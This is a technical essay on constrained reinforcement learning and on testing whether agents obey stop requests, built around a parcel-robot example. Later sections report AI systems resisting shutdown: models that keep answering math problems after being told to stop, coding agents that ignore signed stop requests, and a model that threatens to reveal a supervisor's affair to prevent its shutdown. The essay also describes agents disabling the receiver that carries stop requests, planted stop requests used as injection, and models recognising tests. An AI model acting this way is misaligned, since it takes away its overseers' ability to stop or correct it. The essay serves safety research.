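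A chance constraint can also encourage deliberate violations, as Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. In their smallest example, one action has no cost and always fails, while another has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the probability of success must be at least 25%, the policy with the lowest expected cost picks each action half the time. In half of all episodes, it therefore picks an action that is certain to fail, although always picking the other action would double the success rate.

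The parcel robot has the same incentive under a chance constraint or a budget. Suppose one parcel in twenty is worth 50 points instead of 10. Ignoring a request gains 48 points on those deliveries and 8 on the rest. With a limit of 0.01, the robot ignores every request it gets while carrying a valuable parcel, and about one in nineteen of the others. The designer meant the limit to allow for accidents, but the robot uses it first on the deliveries where ignoring a request gains the most points.

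Schmid and colleagues remove this incentive by counting only the cost of successful runs. They tested the change on a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with a probability of 0.6. The standard policy sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy. With the new objective, the average cost of a successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7. Their guarantees cover the error from dividing a continuous space into a grid, but not the error of a neural network.

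A designer could apply the same idea to stopping by cancelling the task reward of any episode with a violation. Ignoring a request would then earn nothing, compared with 2 for obeying, whatever the parcel was worth. The robot that misreads 2% of requests would still earn about 9.2 by working, so it would have no reason to stay in the depot. This avoids the two main problems with a fixed penalty, which can be too small for a valuable task or large enough to cause idleness. But it still trades compliance against reward, so a change that raised the reward by 5% and added a violation to 1% of episodes would look worthwhile. Obeying also has to earn something, or the robot has no reason to prefer it.

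### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes. With α at 0.1 and 100 test episodes, it is the average of the ten highest costs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, illustrate how CVaR differs from the average over all episodes, using a budget of 25. If 90 episodes have zero cost and ten have a cost of 100 each, the average is 10, well within budget, but the CVaR is 100. Tetteh and Fleming write the worst tenth as 0.1, but *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* would write it as 0.9.

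The choice of α matters when violations cluster in a few episodes. One robot might ignore one request in each of 10% of episodes, while another ignores ten requests in each of 1%. Both have an average cost of 0.1 per episode and a CVaR of 1 for the worst tenth of episodes. They differ only when α is set to measure the worst hundredth, where the first robot has a CVaR of 1 and the second has a CVaR of 10.

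Tetteh and Fleming measured both quantities for five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with many hazards. These are their results for the task on which they tested all five, again with a budget of 25:

| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
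| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO met the budget on average, but it gave up nearly all task performance to do so, and the cost in its worst episodes was still more than five times the budget. On two harder tasks, the CVaR reached 18 times the budget. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) constrains CVaR during training, but Tetteh and Fleming note that its main benchmark tables report only the average cost, which would hide high costs in the worst episodes, like CPO's.

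They then tried four families of stricter methods, including two that respond to CVaR directly. One family adjusts the multiplier using the recent episodes with the highest cost. Another trains a critic to predict the distribution of future cost as 32 quantiles, and penalises actions by the average of the highest ones. On the navigation task, no setting brought the CVaR within budget. As the penalty grew, the return approached zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130.

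Results differed on walking and running tasks, where the cost came from exceeding a speed limit. Several methods met the limit in the worst tenth of episodes without losing most of their return. One adapted the approach of *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which explores using optimistic estimates of reward and cost so that a strict penalty doesn't make the agent too cautious. An ordinary multiplier with a lower budget also worked. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the outcome depends on whether the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and well rewarded.

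By that standard, stop compliance should be one of the easier cases. Nine deliveries in ten contain no request and earn the full reward without any risk, and obeying in the tenth loses only 8 points. But violations are so rare that the critic can fail to predict them. The highest of 32 evenly spaced quantiles lies at about the 98th percentile, so even a perfectly trained critic would predict a cost of zero for an action with a 1% chance of a violation. Its prediction would reflect the risk once a request had arrived, but not when the robot was deciding whether to take a noisy street where it might miss one.

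CVaR constraints offer no guarantee with deep networks. Tetteh and Fleming note that, with such networks, a multiplier doesn't even guarantee the average.

### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

Sootla and colleagues aim for an almost-sure constraint. Their method, Sauté RL, gives the agent an extra input z that shows how much of the episode's budget remains. It starts at d and falls with each cost c:

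z ← (z − c)/γ_c, where γ_c is the discount factor for the cost

In their experiments γ_c is 1, so z is the budget minus the costs so far. Once z is negative, a penalty n replaces the task reward at every later step. This change is in the environment, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it.

Sootla and colleagues prove that if n is infinite and the best policy still has a finite score, that policy is also the best one under the almost-sure constraint. Training needs a finite n, which only approximates the constraint. In the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but raising it to 10,000 or more increased the number again. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems from mixing such large penalties with task costs between 0 and 1.

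On a simpler pendulum, every test episode stayed within budget with three different training algorithms, while CPO and the Lagrangian versions all had episodes over budget. Sootla and colleagues describe these policies as safe with probability one. But the evidence is 100 episodes for each of five training runs, and policies that went over budget once in 1,000 episodes would have a 61% chance of passing this test. On Safety Gym, where robots navigate around hazards, a few episodes went over budget. Most episodes earned as much reward as with a Lagrange multiplier, but a few earned much less and lowered the average, apparently because the robot put safety first. A CVaR constraint, tested as an approximation to the almost-sure constraint, still left a significant number of episodes over budget.

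Later tests of Sauté RL gave mixed results. Mani and colleagues found that it had the lowest cost per step of their baselines on a navigation task. Tetteh and Fleming included four versions of it among their stricter methods, and none kept the worst tenth of episodes within budget on a similar task. These results are compatible because cost per step is also an average, so it can be low even when some episodes exceed the budget.

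A stop requirement usually has a budget of zero, and Mani and colleagues left Sauté RL out of their walking tasks because it doesn't apply there. With a zero budget, z stays at 0 until the first violation, so it gives the agent no warning. The change to the reward could still help. A parcel robot that ignored a request would get penalties instead of the 10 points for delivery, so it would gain nothing by disobeying, however valuable the parcel. Because the penalties continue until the robot stops, it would also have a reason to obey a repeated request. With an infinite penalty, though, a robot that sometimes misreads requests would again do best by never leaving the depot.

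The theorem describes the best possible policy, so it doesn't carry over to a network that training has brought only close to the best.

### Constraints on every step

A limit on an episode's total cost lets the agent choose when to incur that cost. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a state-wise constraint as a hard limit on the cost of every transition. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) applies the limit to all possible episodes from all possible starting states, which would include the tenth depot even if the robot seldom started there.

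The algorithms for this problem enforce a weaker constraint. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) includes the highest cost so far in the state. Whenever a step sets a new maximum, the algorithm records the increase. These increases add up to the highest cost of the episode, so the algorithm can constrain the expected maximum just as CPO constrains an expected total. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) notes that this guarantee holds only in expectation.

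If the stop cost is 0 or 1, the expected maximum is the probability of at least one violation, so the algorithm enforces a chance constraint. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) presents a method designed to satisfy the limit with high probability rather than only in expectation. This is closer to the definition but still allows some violations. In all of these algorithms, a deep network has to learn the constraint from estimated costs, so training aims for the hard limit in the definition but doesn't guarantee it.

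### Enforcing the stop outside the policy

A designer can also enforce compliance outside the network. An action mask removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses, and a shield, or safety filter, checks the chosen action and replaces it if necessary. A simple rule for stop compliance is to allow only the stopping routine once an authorised request has arrived. In a language model agent, the program that carries out the model's tool calls could do the same by blocking every further call.

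This guarantee holds under function approximation because it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. A masked action has a probability of exactly zero, which training alone rarely achieves. The filter of Rietz and colleagues also rules out actions completely, but it relies on learned stop values, while a mask based directly on the shutdown request needs no such estimate. Masking reduces task reward by the same amount as perfect obedience.

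The mask must still receive the request and recognise it as authorised, and the stopping routine must be safe. A button press is easy to recognise, but a shouted instruction may need another network to interpret it, which brings back the risk of misreading. Stopping a vehicle or a heavy machine safely may take a series of actions, and a filter for those actions needs a model of how the machine moves. Mestres and colleagues note that such filters can guarantee the safety of the whole system but don't address how to find the best policy under the constraint.

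Like the overrides described earlier, a mask affects what the robot learns, and under some algorithms the robot can learn to disable the receiver. The mask has to cover that action too, so the designer must again list every way to block a request. The robot must also be unable to change the mask. Provoking requests and starting helpers that keep working after the robot stops need separate rules, because both happen before the mask takes effect.

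*Learn With Imagination* combines a filter with a constraint on the policy. During training, the filter replaces each unsafe action with a safe one, so no real violation occurs. The algorithm records the violation that would have happened and trains the policy to keep these imaginary violations within a limit. The policy is evaluated without the filter, so it has to be safe by itself.

The parcel robot could train the same way, with a stop cost of 1 each time the mask blocked an attempt to carry on after a request. The designer would then know how often the policy would have disobeyed, without the robot ignoring any real request. The learned policy would still have all the limits of a constraint on the average, so the operator should leave the mask on when the robot goes into use.

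## Why stopping learned in training can fail in deployment, and how to test for it

A robot can obey stop requests less often in use than in training, even though its policy hasn't changed. The operator's requests may come at different moments, in different words or through a different channel. Researchers call such a difference between training and use a distribution shift. Part of its effect is arithmetic, because the compliance rate is an average over situations and changes when their mix changes. The rest depends on what the network learned, which the training objective doesn't determine.

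### How far a shift can raise the stop cost

Suppose training is over and the policy stays fixed. Write P(e) for the probability of an episode e in training, Q(e) for its probability in use, and c(e) for its stop cost. Then:

stop cost in use = Σ Q(e) c(e) = Σ [Q(e)/P(e)] P(e) c(e) ≤ M × stop cost in training

Here M is the largest value of Q(e)/P(e) over all episodes e. The policy's action probabilities cancel because they appear in both P and Q, so M depends only on how the robot's surroundings have changed.

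In the parcel example, suppose a tenth of the requests in training come late in the delivery, and the trained robot ignores these and obeys the rest. Its stop cost is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, exactly on budget. The firm then moves the robot to a district where most trouble starts at the customer's door, so 60% of requests come late. Requests are no more frequent overall, but episodes with a late request are now six times as common, so M is 6 and the stop cost rises to 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The robot's average task reward also rises, from 9.28 to 9.68, so an operator who watches only the deliveries would think it had improved.

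A robot that ignores one stop request in ten at random, whether the request comes early or late, has the same stop cost and reward in training as the first robot. In the new district, its stop cost stays at 0.01. Both robots meet a budget of 0.01 in training, so that budget gives the designer no reason to prefer this one.

M grows quickly with episode length because an episode's probability is a product with one factor per step. If each step can be 1% more likely in use than in training, M can reach 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, after 500 steps. A training cost of 0.01 then gives a bound of 1.45, which is useless. Sorting requests into kinds helps more. If kind k makes up a share q_k of requests and the robot ignores a share f_k of them, it ignores Σ q_k f_k of all requests. As long as each f_k stays the same in use, the total cannot exceed the largest f_k, however the mix changes. For the robot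 that ignores late requests, the largest f_k is 1, and reporting test results for early and late requests separately would have shown this before the move.

If the expected stop cost is exactly zero in training, it stays zero in deployment whenever M is finite, since M × 0 = 0. But if some episode has a positive probability in deployment and zero probability in training, M is infinite and there is no bound. Suppose a robot obeyed every stop request in training, but 5% of requests in deployment arrive as typed messages, which it never received in training. If it ignores them all, its stop cost is 0.005. With 200 robots making 20 deliveries a day each, that is 20 ignored requests a day.

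### What remains of the ranking after training

The algorithm determines whether a strict ranking still affects the agent's choices after training. An agent that filters its actions keeps its estimated stop values and checks them before every move. Suppose the robot receives a typed request to stop and estimates the stop cost of carrying on at 0.3 instead of the true 1. With any tolerance below 0.3, the filter still rules out carrying on. With a penalty of 9 instead of a filter, carrying on would score 10 − 9 × 0.3 = 7.3 against 2 for stopping, so the robot would ignore the request. A strict ranking can therefore still make the robot stop when the underestimate is too large for a moderate penalty to do so.

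The tolerance can't absorb every error. If the network doesn't detect that the typed text is a request, it assigns both actions a stop cost near zero, and the robot carries on because that earns more task reward. Overestimating the cost can make the robot stop unnecessarily. If the network wrongly predicts a cost of 0.06 for entering an unfamiliar street and zero for standing still, a tolerance of 0.05 is too small to let the robot leave the corner.

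A policy network trained with a multiplier, CPO or LPPO has no such filter. The designer normally deploys only the network that picks the actions, without the critics, multiplier or budget. Stopping took priority during training, but the deployed network doesn't consult a rule that puts stopping first. Mani and colleagues point out that learned policies and value functions predict unreliably where the agent has limited knowledge. A robot that seldom gets a stop request near the end of its route has limited knowledge of how to respond to one there.

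In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new situation stays competent rather than becoming confused, but it pursues a goal that agreed with the intended one throughout training and no longer does. Suppose a light on a robot's display flashed with every stop request in training. A robot that learned to stop when the light flashes and one that learned to stop when someone asks would both have zero stop cost. If a typed request then arrives without the light, the first robot keeps going and delivers its parcel on time. More training of the same kind can't separate the two rules, so the designer needs episodes with requests but no light, and others in which the light flashes for an unrelated reason.

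Thorstad sets out a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) showing that, under certain assumptions, an agent can be very unlikely to choose shutdown in a new state. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in the training states. They then place it in a new state, from which it can shut down or move on to other new states. Any reward function that favours shutting down can be altered by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward of a state to which the agent can keep returning. If the agent discounts the future little enough, the altered function favours carrying on. Training never reached either state, so both functions fit it equally well. Adding more states of this sort adds more altered functions, and can make the chance that the agent favours shutdown arbitrarily small.

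Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because it implies that nothing an agent learns in training affects what it does in a new state. Current models learn features that carry over to new states. In his example, a model that has learned to leave other people's garden snakes alone will probably leave an albino snake alone too. He seems right, and without the assumption the theorem's bleak figure no longer follows. But his objection doesn't yield another figure. Whether a robot treats a typed message like a button press depends on which features it learned, and finding out requires testing the robot. Thorstad also accepts that present training may give agents too little experience with shutdown requests.

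### Training for the worst case

A designer who expects a shift can try to train for it with a robust CMDP. The designer specifies an uncertainty set, a collection of transition probabilities that might hold in deployment. Training aims to maximise the lowest expected reward across the set while keeping the highest expected stop cost within budget. A policy that achieves this keeps its expected stop cost within budget if the real transition probabilities are in the set.

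Suppose the set contains every share of late requests from 10% to 60%. A robot that obeys all early requests may then ignore at most one late request in six, because 0.1 × 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.01. The best policy for the whole set ignores one request in ten, whether early or late, and earns 9.28 at every share in the set. The robust version therefore distinguishes between the two robots that the ordinary budget treated as equal. It still limits only an average and still allows a robot to ignore some requests.

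The guarantee holds only within the set. Much of the theory assumes a "rectangular" set, in which the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently, for instance within a fixed distance of those used in training. Such a set can cover more late requests or a slippery road, but it covers typed messages only if the designer included them in the state description. A wider set can also limit how often the robot works. If the robot might misread anything from 2% to 20% of requests, its worst-case stop cost is 0.02. With a budget of 0.01, it can then work in only half of its episodes, even if it turns out to misread 2%.

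Lagrange multipliers work less well here. In an ordinary CMDP, the algorithm can train on task reward minus λ times the stop cost, because both come from the same environment. Here, the worst reward and the worst stop cost can come from different environments. For the robot that ignores only late requests, the worst reward (9.28) occurs where late requests are rare, and the worst stop cost (0.06) where they are common. According to *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025), the proof of strong duality fails because the worst environment depends on the policy, and the standard method for robust problems can't find the best policy even for a fixed λ. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* points out that the apparently contrary result in *Distributionally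 Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) concerns a different class of policies.

Even where duality holds, training can get stuck. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, proved that this can happen with only two possible environments. At one policy, the gradient that would improve the task in the first environment cancels the gradient that would reduce the violation in the second, so the algorithm stays at a policy that isn't the best. They proposed a method that follows one gradient at a time, with what they believed was the first guarantee of finding a near-optimal policy. They later withdrew the guarantee in an erratum because its proof relied on an identity that is false in general. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that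 the problem is NP-hard even for rectangular sets, and that even deciding whether any policy meets every budget is NP-hard.

The algorithm in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* enforces constraints without a multiplier. If the policy violates a constraint, the algorithm reduces that violation; otherwise it improves task reward. It keeps the best policy found so far that is within tolerance of every limit. On a small grid, it learned a long, safe route, while the non-robust version took a short one that becomes dangerous when the floor is slippery. Its guarantee allows an error in both reward and constraint that grows with the size of the uncertainty set, so it weakens as the range of conditions widens. For a stop budget of 0.01, the error could easily exceed the budget.

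Checking a policy is easier than finding the best one. For many standard uncertainty sets, the designer can efficiently compute a given policy's worst-case cost if the states fit in a table, so they can train by any method and calculate the worst case afterwards. With a deep network, they have to rely mostly on testing to estimate it.

### Constrained policies on unfamiliar patients

There is little evidence on how well constrained policies keep satisfying their constraints when deployment differs from training, and the closest measurement comes from medicine. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used eight constrained algorithms, including CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, to train policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. They trained each policy on a single patient, then tested it on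 other patients who differed in ways the policy couldn't observe, such as their sensitivity to insulin.

Seven of the algorithms kept the training patient's blood glucose in the target range 83% to 89% of the time, but only 74% to 78% of the time with new patients. The eighth did badly on both. Good training results were also little help in choosing an algorithm, since the gap between the best and worst of the seven shrank from 6.6 points to 3.6 with new patients.

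The study shows that meeting a constraint in training is a poor substitute for a test under new conditions, but its results have limits. Time in range is a clinical outcome related to the cost that the algorithms constrained, but not identical to it. Training used only one patient, and a varied group might well have narrowed the gap. The study also has no unconstrained algorithm for comparison, so it doesn't show that constraints carry over worse than other learned behaviour.

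Kwon and colleagues recovered part of the loss with a shield that predicts each patient's glucose and steers the policy away from doses that look dangerous. In type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, the shield added 14 points for PPO-Lagrangian. In type 1, it made two of the eight algorithms slightly worse. A simpler shield with fixed rules often did harm, because a large correction for high glucose caused low glucose, which triggered a meal, and the cycle repeated.

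They prove that a dose their shield permits is safe with a given probability if the forecasts are accurate enough with that probability. The guarantee therefore depends on the forecasts, which also have to be accurate for new patients. The shield they built also only makes a flagged dose less likely, without ruling it out. The mask described earlier needs no forecast, but it can still miss a request in an unfamiliar form.

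### Designing a stop test

Since the mix of requests will change, a test should measure the failure rate for each kind of request. For the parcel robot, the designer might vary four things:

| What to vary | Examples |
|---|---|
| Timing | Before setting off, halfway, just before the door |
| Wording | A bare order, an order with a reason, a polite request |
| Channel | Button, radio, typed message, shout |
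| Stakes | A parcel worth 10, 50 or 500 |

These give 108 combinations. The designer should keep at least one wording and one channel out of training altogether, because a test that repeats the training conditions can't show whether the agent will obey under new ones.

A failure is any request after which the robot or something it started is still running at the deadline, whatever the reason. The result should be failures per request sent rather than per episode, because the robot that ignores late requests has a violation in only 1% of episodes but ignores 10% of requests, including all of the late ones. Unlike the stop cost used in training, the test should count from the moment a request is sent, so that it also catches a robot that has disabled its receiver. Some requests should come from people with no authority to stop the robot, since a robot that stops for anybody would otherwise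 get a perfect score.

Suppose the robot passes with no failures. If it ignores each request with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that the result leaves reasonably open:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a test of 1,000 requests with no failures puts the failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If the rate were 0.3%, the next 1,000 requests would have about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. At that rate, the operator with 200 robots, who sends 400 requests a day, would see more than one ignored per day on average. To show that the fleet ignores fewer than one request a year, the tester would need about 438,000 requests without a failure.

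Splitting the test requests among combinations loosens the bound on the failure rate for each one. If a tester spreads 3,000 requests over the 108 combinations, each gets about 28, and a combination with no observed failures could still have a failure rate of up to 10%. A simulator can supply more requests. With real robots, it makes sense to concentrate on the combinations that look most likely to fail, such as a valuable parcel close to the door.

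The rule also assumes independent results. Biyani and colleagues found no failures in 3,000 responses from each of four language models on one set of tasks. If those responses were independent, the rule would put each model's failure rate below 0.1%. But they came from only 50 recorded work sessions, each interrupted at several points and in several ways. If a model's responses within a session always had the same outcome, there would be only 50 independent results, and the bound would be about 6%. The correct bound is somewhere between 0.1% and 6%.

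They account for this clustering by resampling whole tasks to calculate their margins of error, which is the right approach when there are some failures. When there are none, every resample also contains none, so the range for Grok 4.6 on one set of about 300 responses is 0.0% to 0.0%. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% if those responses were independent, and about 6% if only the 50 tasks were independent.

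### What language models do when told to stop

The best-known test of this kind is the experiment by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish. According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model that went on to answer later problems counted as resisting. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

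The models had a task to finish and no instruction to put shutdown first. When the researchers added one to the user's prompt, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when the prompt made clear that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when the prompt said that this instruction took priority over literally any other. That last prompt states a strict ranking, and Grok 4 still violated it in one of fifty runs. Benavoli and colleagues report that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's prompt.

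Thorstad warns against reading much into this, because it was a single study of one harmless task, and most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4 once the models had clear instructions. He also cites a Google DeepMind team that eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply with the shutdown, and separately by giving the reason for it. These are good objections to the forecast of catastrophe he is arguing against, but the last one is less reassuring for someone who needs a dependable stop request. If a careful explanation takes a model from frequent resistance to none, its obedience depends heavily on wording, and an operator in a hurry may not choose the wording that works.

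Biyani and colleagues varied the wording, the timing and the task on newer models. They took records of agents working on programming tasks, cut each record short, inserted a request to shut down and recorded the model's reply. They tested seven models with six wordings at ten points in each of 150 tasks, 50 from each of three collections, for a total of 63,000 tests. The model could ask the system to check the request's signature before deciding. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 1.4% on SWE-chat (a collection of real developers' sessions) and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.

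They also ran a version without signatures, in which a request was only a line of text, and a third in which they planted the request inside a file or query result that the agent had to read. In the planted case, the right response was to ignore it. These are the results on Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Failed to stop, signed request | Failed to stop, unsigned request | Wrongly stopped, planted request |
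|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that stopped most readily for a genuine request were also the easiest to stop with a planted one. Fable 5's results in the other two columns suggest that its apparent disobedience in the second was mostly caution about whom to obey. A stop test that gives the agent no way to check authority therefore partly measures caution.

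Doubt about authority doesn't explain all the failures. On SWE-chat, about three fifths of them came after the model had received confirmation that the signature was valid. Some models said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Others received a warning that their token budget was nearly exhausted and that they must stop at once, but treated it as a reason to hurry. These stated reasons may not be the real ones, and Biyani and colleagues don't claim that they are. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) includes a similar caution that when a small model has to choose between continuing and stopping, choosing to continue doesn't demonstrate a motive of self-preservation.

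The breakdown by wording illustrates the ratio bound. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 6.1% of all requests but with 18.2% of those that simply told it to stop, which made up a sixth of the test. If an operator used only this wording, M would be 6, and the bound would allow a failure rate of up to 36.6%. The actual rate would be 18.2%, about three times the rate on the whole test.

Thorstad expects models to comply more often with requests to stop that are urgent and give good reasons. The results only partly support this. A message explaining that the requesting team had cancelled the task produced the fewest failures in all three collections. A message about a production emergency was urgent and also gave a reason, yet it was among the messages with the most failures on Terminal-Bench 2 and SWE-chat. Models that failed to comply with it usually questioned whether it was genuine.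 A reason may help when it makes finishing the task pointless, and urgency may make a request look like a trick.

Failure rates also varied with the timing of the request, but in no consistent direction, and testing only at the halfway point would have missed this. DeepSeek's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% to 6.1% between the earliest and latest requests, while Qwen's on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%.

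The result also depends on how one counts failures. On the two benchmarks, most models that failed to comply issued the next command without refusing, so a monitor that looked for refusals would have missed them. On SWE-chat, by contrast, nearly a fifth of the failures were replies in which the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, which may only reflect confusion about the options.

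The method tests only what a model does after a request arrives, so a model that talked its operator out of ever sending one would get a perfect score. This is a large gap, which Biyani and colleagues acknowledge. Thorstad describes a separate experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which a model had a chance to prevent a shutdown beforehand. Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

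### When a model can recognise the test

A model that can tell a test from real work may behave differently in the two. If some feature always distinguishes them, no test episode matches a real one, so M in the ratio bound is infinite and the rule of three bounds the failure rate only in tests.

Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. With the shutdown exchange included, the estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Transcripts of real use averaged 0.81, so by this measure the SWE-chat tests were about as realistic as real use. The shutdown request itself accounted for much of the SWE-chat estimate, since the same sessions averaged only 0.43 before it.

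This doesn't show whether the tested models noticed anything, or whether noticing changed what they did. Across the three collections, failures didn't consistently increase with how easy the collection was to recognise. Terminal-Bench was the easiest to recognise and had the most failures, while SWE-bench was nearly as easy and had the fewest. The collections differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether recognition affected failures.

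An operator can avoid the problem by testing during real work. The parcel robots already receive 400 requests a day, which serve as a test if someone records the outcomes for each kind of request. For rarer kinds, the operator can send unannounced drills, which are genuine requests, so the robot has no way to recognise them as tests. Forty drills a day would reduce task reward by 320 points, less than 1% of the fleet's total, and would supply 1,000 results in 25 days. A robot that ignores a drill also does less harm than one that ignores an emergency. But drills cover only the conditions in which the robots already work, so the operator would need to test again before sending the robots to another district or changing how requests reach them.
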